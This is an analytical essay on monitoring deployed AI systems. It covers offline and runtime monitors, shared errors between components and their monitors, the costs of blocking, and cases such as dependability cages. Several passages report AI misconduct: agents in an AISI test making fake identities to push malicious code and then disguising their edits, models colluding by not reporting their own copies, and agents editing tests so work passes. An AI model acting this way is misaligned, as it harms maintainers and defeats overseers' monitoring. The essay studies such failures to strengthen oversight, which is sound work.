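*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) divides monitoring after deployment into six categories. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, so it includes live checks and field studies as well as offline review.

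The middle column of the table shows, for each category, what an offline monitor could learn from good records. The last column lists problems from the report.

| Category | What offline records can show | Problems that Rao and colleagues describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Errors and drift, once correct answers are available | Missing ground truth, and no established baselines or thresholds |
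| Operational: is the service consistent? | Outages, delays and failed calls | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | What users typed, corrected or abandoned | Little knowledge of who the users are or what they intend |
| Security: can the system resist attacks and misuse? | Attacks that leave traces in requests or actions | Systems that behave differently under monitoring |
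| Compliance: does the system follow laws and rules? | Breaches of rules that someone has turned into checks | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations, and changing laws |
| Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing? | Patterns of use | Harms spread over thousands of people, each too small to notice |

Offline records are most useful for the functionality and operational categories, where the relevant events either happen inside the system or eventually provide a correct answer to compare its output with. They are least useful for large-scale impacts. If an AI tutor slightly weakens the writing of thousands of students, every transcript may still look helpful, so researchers would need to study the students to find the effect.

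Rao and colleagues report practitioners' views and published concerns, but don't measure how common each gap is. Both the workshops and the papers covered the operational and compliance categories less, so the shorter lists of problems in those categories aren't evidence that monitoring works better there. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and companies have since extended their monitoring of agents.

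**Logging.** When a system's parts run on many machines, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant, so a reviewer may be unable to tell which of two agents acted first. Records are also missing when employees use AI services through personal accounts or devices. An employer's monitor could read all the company's logs and still miss this use.

**Shared information.** The developer of a model may not know how it is used unless the company that deploys it monitors that use and shares what it learns. Activity logs may contain personal data that the company can't legally share without consent, and its promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. As a result, knowledge of how the model works internally and of what happened to its users may be split between the developer and the deployer.

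Public incident databases only partly fill this gap. Each uses its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Like user complaints, these incidents are a targeted sample with unknown weights, so they can reveal a new kind of failure but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

Practitioners lack agreed standards for what to measure and how. Some participants were unsure what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly, and how often to monitor is still an open question. Another participant said people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results. When companies announce that they found no failures, they could easily improve on this by reporting how many records they reviewed, how they chose them, and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate.

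Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for an offline monitor. The developer can't recall the copies and usually receives no records of their use, so its own monitor covers none of that use. Only the people running the model can keep and review the records.

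## Whether the monitor fails together with the component

Even a monitor that reads every record adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the component. In their design principles, Kaakai and Raffi warn against shared causes of failure, but a monitor built as separate software can still share the component's errors. For this purpose, a monitor is independent if it is no more likely to misjudge cases the component got wrong than cases the component got right.

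Suppose a component errs in 2% of a million records. If its monitor misses 10% of errors at random, 2,000 errors go undetected. If the monitor misses 60% of the errors that this component makes, 12,000 go undetected. The same monitor could have both miss rates, depending on which errors it checks. A developer who tests it on another model's errors, or on errors that people invented, may measure a 10% miss rate and never learn that the rate is 60% for this component.

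Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. The same arithmetic applies to a component and its monitor:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If the component gets 2% of cases wrong and the monitor would misjudge 10% of all cases, the first term is 0.2%. A correlation of only 0.24 raises the total to 1.2%. The total can't exceed 2%, which it reaches when the monitor misses every error the component makes.

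Correlation between two models' errors increases their joint failure rate proportionally more when errors are rare. If each model is wrong 25% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 6.3% of cases. A correlation of 0.25 raises that to 10.9%. If each is wrong only 2% of the time, the same correlation raises the joint failure rate from 0.04% to 0.53%. Most experiments on shared errors use questions that models often get wrong, so they may understate how much a more independent monitor would help with rare failures.

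### Where shared errors come from

Models trained on similar data can learn the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A monitor with the same misconception as a legal assistant would approve the assistant's wrong advice.

The problem is worse when the monitor and the component are the same model. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The models weren't told who had written each answer, and the analysis accounted for some models' errors being easier to accept than others'.

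Two different systems can also fail together because they share a gap in their specification. Suppose a bank's written policy omits the rule that large refunds need a second approval. The bank's agent follows the policy and issues large refunds alone, and the monitor flags nothing because it checks the agent against the same policy. Replacing the monitor with another company's model, or with a simple rule-based program, would not help.

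The component may also have written part of the record, as when Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led Anthropic's monitor to treat a real attack as a simulation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. So a monitor's agreement with an agent's account of its own work may be weak evidence that the account is true. A payment log that the agent can't write to is better evidence.

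The position of an action in the conversation can also affect how a model rates it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action twice, once in a new conversation and once as a follow-up to their own earlier turn. The models tended to rate it as safer or more correct in the follow-up. When they rated their own code patches in a new conversation, their ratings separated working from broken patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as their previous turn, and to 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same turn. In one setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

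An offline monitor can avoid most of this bias by reading the record in a new conversation, which an agent reviewing its own work at the end of a task can't do. Developers may not notice this difference in testing, because most test sets contain actions that another model or a person produced, and the bias was much weaker for those.

### A safer controller in a less safe vehicle

A monitor can become less effective even if it shares no software, training data or sensors with the component. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. The monitor was a conventional program that detected obstacles with a separate laser sensor and triggered emergency braking.

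The researchers saved the controller at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. They ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trips that ended in a crash, with emergency braking available for the last two seconds, and recorded whether the monitor prevented the crash.

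The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth, which had the most training. The figures are crashes per 100 km, calculated from the published rates.

| Traffic | Controller | Without the monitor | Prevented by the monitor | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Second version | 50 | 38 (76%) | 12 |
| Normal | Fifth version | 29 | 17 (57%) | 12 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second version | 69 | 52 (75%) | 17 |
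| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth version | 51 | 31 (60%) | 20 |

In heavier traffic, without the monitor, the fifth controller would have crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor the car crashed 18% more often. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could prevent anyway, and had added some that the monitor couldn't.

Across all four traffic levels, the car averaged 15.4 crashes per 100 km with the second controller and 17.4 with the fifth. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 10.7 for the fifth, 39% too low.

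These controllers were very immature, since even the best one crashed every few kilometres. The simulation also ignored crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. But the controller had not trained against the monitor, so the effect can happen without pressure to evade detection.

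The monitor in this study ran at runtime, but an offline monitor's recall depends on the component in the same way. Suppose an agent has 100 failures a month, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle, and the monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. It flags 80 failures, so its recall is 80%. An update to the agent then removes 70 of the obvious failures. The monitor now flags between 13 and 14 of the remaining 30, so its recall has fallen to 45%, although the monitor itself hasn't changed. An operator who still assumes 80% recall would estimate about 17 failures a month instead of 30.

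The update in this example is still an improvement, because the number of missed failures falls from 20 to between 16 and 17. But continuing to use the recall measured during development would be a mistake.

### How similar language models' errors are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of shared mistakes called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

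CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 52% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.5. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B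 and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

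Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first, accuracy had a larger effect than coming from the same company, and the most accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. A monitor from another supplier may therefore be less independent of the component than it seems.

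Part of the measured similarity may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. If one wrong option is especially tempting, two models may choose it without having much else in common. This matters less to an operator, who has the same problem whatever causes the shared error. A bigger limitation is that these studies mostly used multiple-choice questions, and monitoring an agent's transcript is a very different task.

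### The strongest model or a different one

The main argument for using the strongest available model as the monitor is that a monitor has to understand what the component did. A weak model may miss errors because the work is too difficult for it, and may also raise more false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that judge models underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

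Gorbett and colleagues provide some support for putting accuracy first. They tested 15 models from five families on a fixed set of true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Based on the formula, the lower correlation might have helped more if errors had been rarer.

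The case for using a different model as the monitor is stronger when the monitor judges answers that a model has generated. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured how much more accurate a model's answers become if the model keeps trying until a verifier accepts one. Accuracy improved most when the verifier came from another model family and least when the model checked its own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but they were better at checking answers from other families.

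One possible reason is that recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, so another check by the same model may add little.

An older model has an advantage as a monitor if the newest one might be deceptive. Researchers have suggested that a misaligned model could recognise the actions of another copy of itself and deliberately not report them. An older model may be less likely to share the newer one's hidden aims, and its developers have had more time to study it. But it may not understand a sophisticated attack, and it could still share the newer model's aims.

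*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model with review by a different model on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by a Claude model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, in new conversations, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the difference between this result and that of two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between the models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, but it suggests that a weak monitor isn't worth choosing just because it is a different model.

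If a company has to use the same model for both roles, it can give the monitor different information. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can catch its own earlier errors when it concentrates on particular claims, looks up new evidence, compares several attempts, or follows checks that people wrote after past failures. The bank agent's monitor could look up whether each refund was due instead of rereading the agent's explanation.

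A strong model from a different family is a reasonable first choice of monitor, but the operator should test it on the component's own failures, because family and general ability are poor substitutes for measuring the specific pair. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset.

### What several monitors add

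Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree on these questions too, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

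Majority voting is a poor rule for catching rare failures, because two monitors that miss a failure can outvote the one that flags it. An operator can instead review anything that at least one monitor flags. If three monitors each miss 10% of failures independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if every monitor misses the same 6% of failures, the group will miss at least 6%. Reviewing every flag also raises the false alarm rate, from 1% for each monitor to as much as 3% for the group.

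Testing monitors in pairs may not reveal how often they all fail together. Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but operators should still count the failures that the whole group of monitors misses.

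Adding a different kind of monitor may help more than adding another language model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a monitor that doesn't call any model, and found that they missed different classes of agent failure. An operator could combine a program that checks payment logs, a language model that reads transcripts, and people who read a random sample. All three could still miss a failure nobody has thought to define, such as the refunds without a second approval.

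### When to validate the monitor again

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the component and the monitor together every time the component changes. Several other changes can also make an old recall figure invalid:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold |
| --- | --- |
| The component gets a new model, new instructions or new tools | It may fail in different ways |
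| The monitor gets a new model, new instructions or a new threshold | It may miss different failures |
| The log changes, for example by leaving out the chain of thought | The monitor may lack evidence it relied on |
| The component gets new tasks or users | The old test set may not represent them |
| Someone discovers a failure that the monitor missed | Other failures of that kind may be in the records |

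The test should use failures that the new version of the component produces. Developers can collect these from tasks with known answers, or plant transcripts in which the new version was instructed to misbehave. Old failures are still useful for checking that an update to the monitor hasn't made it worse, but they don't measure how well it catches new failures. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend using ground truth to calibrate each combination of model and judge.

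A large drop in recall is fairly easy to detect. With 50 failures from the new version, a monitor with 90% recall should flag about 45, and one with 60% recall about 30. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 2 points would take about 860 failures, which few operators will have. Until operators have tested the monitor on the new version, they should treat its recall as unknown and have people read more random records.

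Because an offline monitor works from stored records, an operator who updates it can run the old and new versions on the same month of activity and review the cases where their results differ. This also shows whether a fall in the number of flags came from a change in the component or in the monitor.

### Checking the monitor itself

Using another language model to check the monitor may only add a third system with the same blind spot. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The operator asks the monitor, in separate queries, whether each of two statements is true: "the user approved this deletion" and "the user did not approve this deletion". If the monitor accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. If two monitors each accept both statements, they share an error.

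After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors the models shared, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. A monitor that never contradicts itself may therefore still often be wrong.

The researchers also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activations. Of the 10% of accepted claims it ranked most suspicious, 31–48% were false, compared with 5–18% of a random selection. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65. The detector could help people decide what to read first, but it would need retesting whenever the task changed.

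Operators can catch some serious faults with simpler checks, such as sending a planted test transcript through the whole pipeline every day and confirming that the alert reaches a person. A similar test would probably have revealed within a day, instead of after almost a year, that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for its contractors.

Someone also has to be responsible for the monitor's recall, preferably from outside the team that built the component, since that team may share its assumptions. That person should have reviewers judge a random sample of records before they see the monitor's verdicts, and compare both sets of verdicts with outcomes where these exist. For the bank, that means checking some refunds against customers' accounts and asking people who know the business whether the policy itself is missing a rule.

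## Trade-offs against runtime monitoring, and how the two are combined

The bank could also connect its monitor to the payment system, so that a flag holds a refund instead of sending a report to a reviewer. The model, its instructions and its threshold could all stay the same. But the monitor would have to return a result within seconds, and a false alarm would delay a refund the bank owes a customer.

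| | Runtime monitor | Offline monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of response | Fast enough to stop the action | Hours to months after the action |
| Computing cost | Must check each action on the available hardware without causing long delays | Can use large models and several passes, or read only a sample |
| Context available | The run so far | The finished run, later outcomes and other runs |
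| Tolerance of false alarms | Low, because each one interrupts harmless work | Higher, because each one costs only a reviewer's time |
| Effect on the component's usefulness | Delays some actions and wrongly blocks others | None directly |
| Privacy of stored records | Can delete the data after each decision | Needs stored records, sometimes for months |
| Burden of certification | Heavy if the safety argument depends on it | Lighter, because it doesn't control anything |

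For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical machine-learning systems, mainly for cars and telecommunications. One said that cars have little spare computing power, so a runtime monitor has to be very light or run on a separate device. The same person worried that checking every detection a second time would hurt performance by rejecting some correct detections.

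An offline monitor can run on another computer and take a minute to check an action that took a tenth of a second. It isn't always cheaper overall than a runtime monitor, as the $400,000 of computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation shows.

Runtime monitors are difficult to certify because safety standards give little guidance on machine learning. According to Heyn and colleagues, companies therefore often rely on a conventional monitor to make the system safe. One interviewee objected that this makes safety depend on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both. Engineers also have to show that a fault in the model can't disturb the monitor, for example by corrupting its memory. An offline monitor on a separate machine avoids most of this work, but a developer who cites its findings as evidence of safety still has to show that the monitor detects failures.

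The privacy difference is often smaller than the table suggests, since many runtime monitors keep logs too.

### When blocking is worth its cost

Suppose a live monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, while an offline monitor sends the same 1% to human review. The cheaper choice depends on six quantities:

- *f*, the share of actions that are real failures
- *H*, the harm per failure
- *r*, the recall, which is the same for both monitors
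- *s*, the share of the harm that a late verdict still prevents
- *B*, the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action
- *R*, the cost of reviewing a false alarm

If failures are rare, nearly all actions are harmless, and the cost of handling correct flags is small enough to ignore. The expected costs per action are then approximately

blocking: *f* × (1 − *r*) × *H* + 0.01 × *B*

later review: *f* × (1 − *r* × *s*) × *H* + 0.01 × *R*

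Blocking prevents all the harm from the failures it catches, and review prevents only the share *s*. If a wrong block costs more than a review, blocking is cheaper once the failure rate exceeds

*f*\* = 0.01 × (*B* − *R*) / (*r* × (1 − *s*) × *H*)

Suppose a failure costs $10,000, wrongly blocking an action costs $20, and reviewing a flagged action costs $5. A runtime monitor blocks actions, and an offline monitor flags them for later review. Each catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, but later review prevents only half the harm from the failures it catches. Blocking is then cheaper when more than one action in 30,000 is a failure. With 20 failures in a million actions, blocking costs about $220,000 and review about $160,000. With 100 failures, blocking costs about $300,000 and review about $600,000.

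Monitoring may also cost more than it saves if failures are rare. In this example, reviewing actions later costs less than having no monitor only if more than about one action in 90,000 is a failure.

The threshold falls as the harm grows. Blocking becomes worthwhile at one failure in 300 actions if a failure costs $100, and at one in 3 million if it costs $1 million. The threshold also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. In the $10,000 example, it rises to one in 6,000 if an undo window lets a late verdict prevent 90% of the harm. If the harm is immediate and irreversible, it falls to one in 60,000, and review has no benefit in this calculation, which leaves out what people learn from the failure. An operator who can't put a plausible upper limit on the harm can't use the formula to justify not blocking.

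The assumption of equal recall often favours the live monitor, which has less context and less time to catch failures. Suppose the live monitor catches 70% of failures and the offline monitor catches 90%, but the offline verdict comes late and prevents only 80% of the harm from the failures it catches. The offline monitor then prevents 72% of all harm and the live monitor 70%, so blocking isn't worthwhile at any failure rate unless a wrong block costs less than a review. That can happen with software agents, where a wrong block may cost a few cents if the agent finds another way to do the task.

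Users' reactions can also undermine the calculation. At the threshold of one failure in 30,000 actions, only about one block in 330 stops a real failure. Users who see hundreds of pointless blocks may start to approve every blocked action or switch the monitor off, which lowers its recall.

It is often better to block only the most suspicious actions and review the other flagged actions later. Suppose the monitor's highest scores cover 60% of failures and 0.1% of harmless actions, and its other flags cover another 30% of failures and 0.9% of harmless actions. If one action in 30,000 is a failure, blocking the first group and reviewing the second costs about $148,000 per million actions. Blocking every flagged action would cost about $233,000, as would reviewing every one. The combination costs less than blocking them all because it blocks fewer harmless actions, and less than reviewing them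 all because it prevents more harm.

Before turning on a block, the operator can estimate these numbers by running the proposed rule on last month's records. Once the block is on, they are harder to measure, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

### Finding the runway during landing

Live monitors for complex tasks can have false-positive rates well above 1%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of monitors for a neural network that locates the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The tests used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. Under a strict standard for how closely its answer had to match the runway's position, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

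They compared three monitors:

- **A check of operating conditions** rejected images taken when the aircraft's position or angle was outside the approved range for landing.
- **A check of the image** measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training images.
- **A check of the network** examined its internal values and rejected detections for which these were unlike the values for correct detections in training.

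The monitors caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors, and rejected 20%, 19% and 8% of the images that the network had judged correctly. Together they caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correctly judged images.

These results are weaker than they look, because the combined monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the check of the network did clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. This comparison slightly undervalues the check of operating conditions, which is meant to keep the system within its approved conditions even when the network could work correctly outside them.

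The researchers then degraded the images. With the lightest added noise, the network was still right on 68% of them, but the image check rejected almost all of them. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82%. The image check rejected every image and so caught every error, while the check of the network caught only 6% of the errors. The two checks fail in different conditions, which is a reason to use both. But Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors make such a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

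The live setting also restricted the design. The network had to run on board in real time, so the researchers chose a small version of a fast type of detector. They check the network with a simple algorithm that is also fast. Most importantly, the correct runway position isn't available during a landing that depends on the network to find it, so the monitors could look only for indirect signs of error.

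An offline monitor could do better after the flight by using the later, closer images to work out where the runway was in the earlier ones. It could then count the network's actual errors and identify which rejections had been unnecessary.

### Developers who review later

A person could act as the runtime monitor by watching an agent work, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* suggests that few people do. It is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. Most never chose to read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others usually glanced at it. They noticed trouble through crude signs, such as an unusually long run.

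The researchers think the main reason was that the developers had split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Intervening was also unreliable. One developer found that correcting an agent mid-run did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the results afterwards, but this was hard too. They had to understand large amounts of code they had not written. After each correction they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. The second shortcut would fail if the agent edited the tests. An offline monitor could help by comparing the plan with the transcript and reporting any changes to the tests.

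Developers reviewed more when the stakes were higher, much as in the cost calculation. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Some also set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Such a list is a simple live block that needs no attention during the run, and a short one causes few false alarms.

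Seventeen interviews, mostly at one company, can't show how common these habits are. Agents have also taken on much longer tasks since 2025, so quick glances probably reveal even less now. Live monitoring of agents therefore has to be mostly automatic, and people are more useful for setting limits beforehand and judging flagged cases.

### When permitted and forbidden actions look alike

Automatic live monitoring is especially hard when an agent's assignment resembles the behaviour the monitor should stop. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agents break into simulated networks to test whether they can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which agents acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs.

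AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to open-source software. The agent responsible created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

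AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, after data had left a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so nearly all the delay was in detection. The alarm had revealed only one symptom of the problem. AISI then established its extent offline, using automated scans and expert review of the transcripts to find the other actions.

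The test's design suggests why live monitoring would have been difficult. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. The assignment included writing attack code and searching for weaknesses, so a monitor that blocked all such activity would have made the test useless.

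Often an action was forbidden only because of its target, and even the target isn't always a reliable guide. An agent could visit GitHub, a site where developers share code, to download a tool or to submit malicious code, and blocking the site would have stopped both. A rule that permits downloads but blocks uploads and new accounts would separate the two, but somebody has to think of it before the run. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that they needed this instruction.

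An offline reviewer can examine the whole sequence, including the fake identities and the later attempt to disguise them, but by then the agent has already contacted the maintainer.

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task, and changes to how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that these changes were in place and that most evaluations could resume. Network controls make monitoring easier because an agent can't attack a real target it can't reach.

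Combining live and offline monitors won't help much if both depend on evidence that is deteriorating. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, if agents' written reasoning becomes less informative, any monitor that relies on it will be less effective, whether it runs live or offline.

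### The dependability cage

Engineers working on automated vehicles have developed a design in which live monitors also choose the records for offline analysis. They call it a dependability cage. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe its development cycle:

1. Engineers build the monitors alongside the driving system and test both in simulations or a laboratory.
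2. In operation, the monitors record new situations and any behaviour that differs from the earlier test results.
3. Engineers analyse these records and use them to improve the next version.

The approach extends shadow mode, which Tesla announced after a 2016 accident where its Autopilot failed to recognise a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. The cage adds live checks that the driving system is working correctly and is in a familiar situation.

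Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, installed such monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3. A function monitor compares the objects detected by two AI models, one using a camera and the other lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. To avoid irrelevant alarms, it compares only objects inside a safety zone whose size and shape depend on the car's speed and steering. An anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. A flag from either monitor starts a recording of the sensor data and the models' outputs, and can also trigger an emergency stop.

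In one test in a car park, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, but the lidar model did not detect a vehicle. The function monitor flagged the disagreement, and the car stopped.

The live monitor could stop the car without knowing which model was right. An engineer who looks at the recording can see that the camera model was wrong and add similar pictures to its training data. If recordings show the car often stops over harmless disagreements, the engineer can instead adjust the monitor's thresholds. Offline analysis can therefore improve both the component and the live monitors.

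In another test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. The researchers retrained the perception model on this recording and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer flagged the scene.

This shows that the cycle can work, but because the second test used nearly the same scene as the first, it doesn't show that the model would recognise someone lying in a different position or on a dark road. Retraining also removed a reason for the monitor to stop the car, so safety in that scene now depends more on the rest of the driving system. The researchers tested each monitor separately, didn't measure error rates, and had not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler perception system that doesn't use AI.

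### Recording what the live monitor missed

Storage is one reason to let flags trigger the recording. According to Aslam and colleagues, the sensors in their project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so a car that drives 100 kilometres a day would produce more than three terabytes daily. A fleet can't easily store that much data from every car.

A recorder triggered only by flags never stores the failures that the live monitors miss. Suppose the camera and lidar models both overlook the same cyclist, and the scene otherwise looks ordinary. The models agree, neither monitor raises a flag, and the car keeps no record. The recordings will therefore contain correct flags and false alarms but no missed failures, and the monitors' recall on them would appear to be 100%, however poor it really was. Retraining on these recordings would mainly improve the system in situations that the monitors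 can already detect.

The remedy is to also record some periods at random, whether or not a monitor raises a flag. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres in a year and its monitors flag 4,000 real failures. The cars also keep a random 1% of all driving, or 10,000 kilometres, and offline analysis of this sample finds ten failures that the monitors missed. Each represents about 100 across the whole fleet, so the monitors missed about 1,000 of roughly 5,000 failures, a recall of about 80%. With only ten missed failures in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be between 68% and 89%, but the triggered recordings alone could not have provided any estimate.

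This works only if the offline analysis can find failures that the live monitors missed, which rerunning the same monitors would not do. An offline monitor could use a larger model, or footage from a few seconds later, when the cyclist was closer and easier to recognise. People could also check some of the recordings.

Random recordings, like random samples of transcripts, seldom include very rare failures. Operators can therefore add recording triggers that don't depend on the monitors, such as hard braking, a collision or a complaint from a passenger. They can also record more of the cases where a monitor's score was just below its threshold. Like any targeted sample, these recordings can't replace the random ones for estimating how many failures the monitors missed.

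The recorder also needs to keep the last minute or so of data in a temporary buffer, so that a recording triggered by a flag shows what led to the flag. Random recordings also intrude on the privacy of passengers and passers-by when nothing has gone wrong. An operator can limit this by deleting each recording after analysis unless it contains a failure or a case needed for later tests.

For language-model agents, storing the text is usually easier than reviewing it, so operators can often keep every transcript and make the random selection later. But the same weakness can appear if a monitor that is cheap to run decides which transcripts a better one reads. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's own agents, with probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, further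 automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Such an audit can reveal what the first layer misses only if it includes traffic that this layer did not flag.
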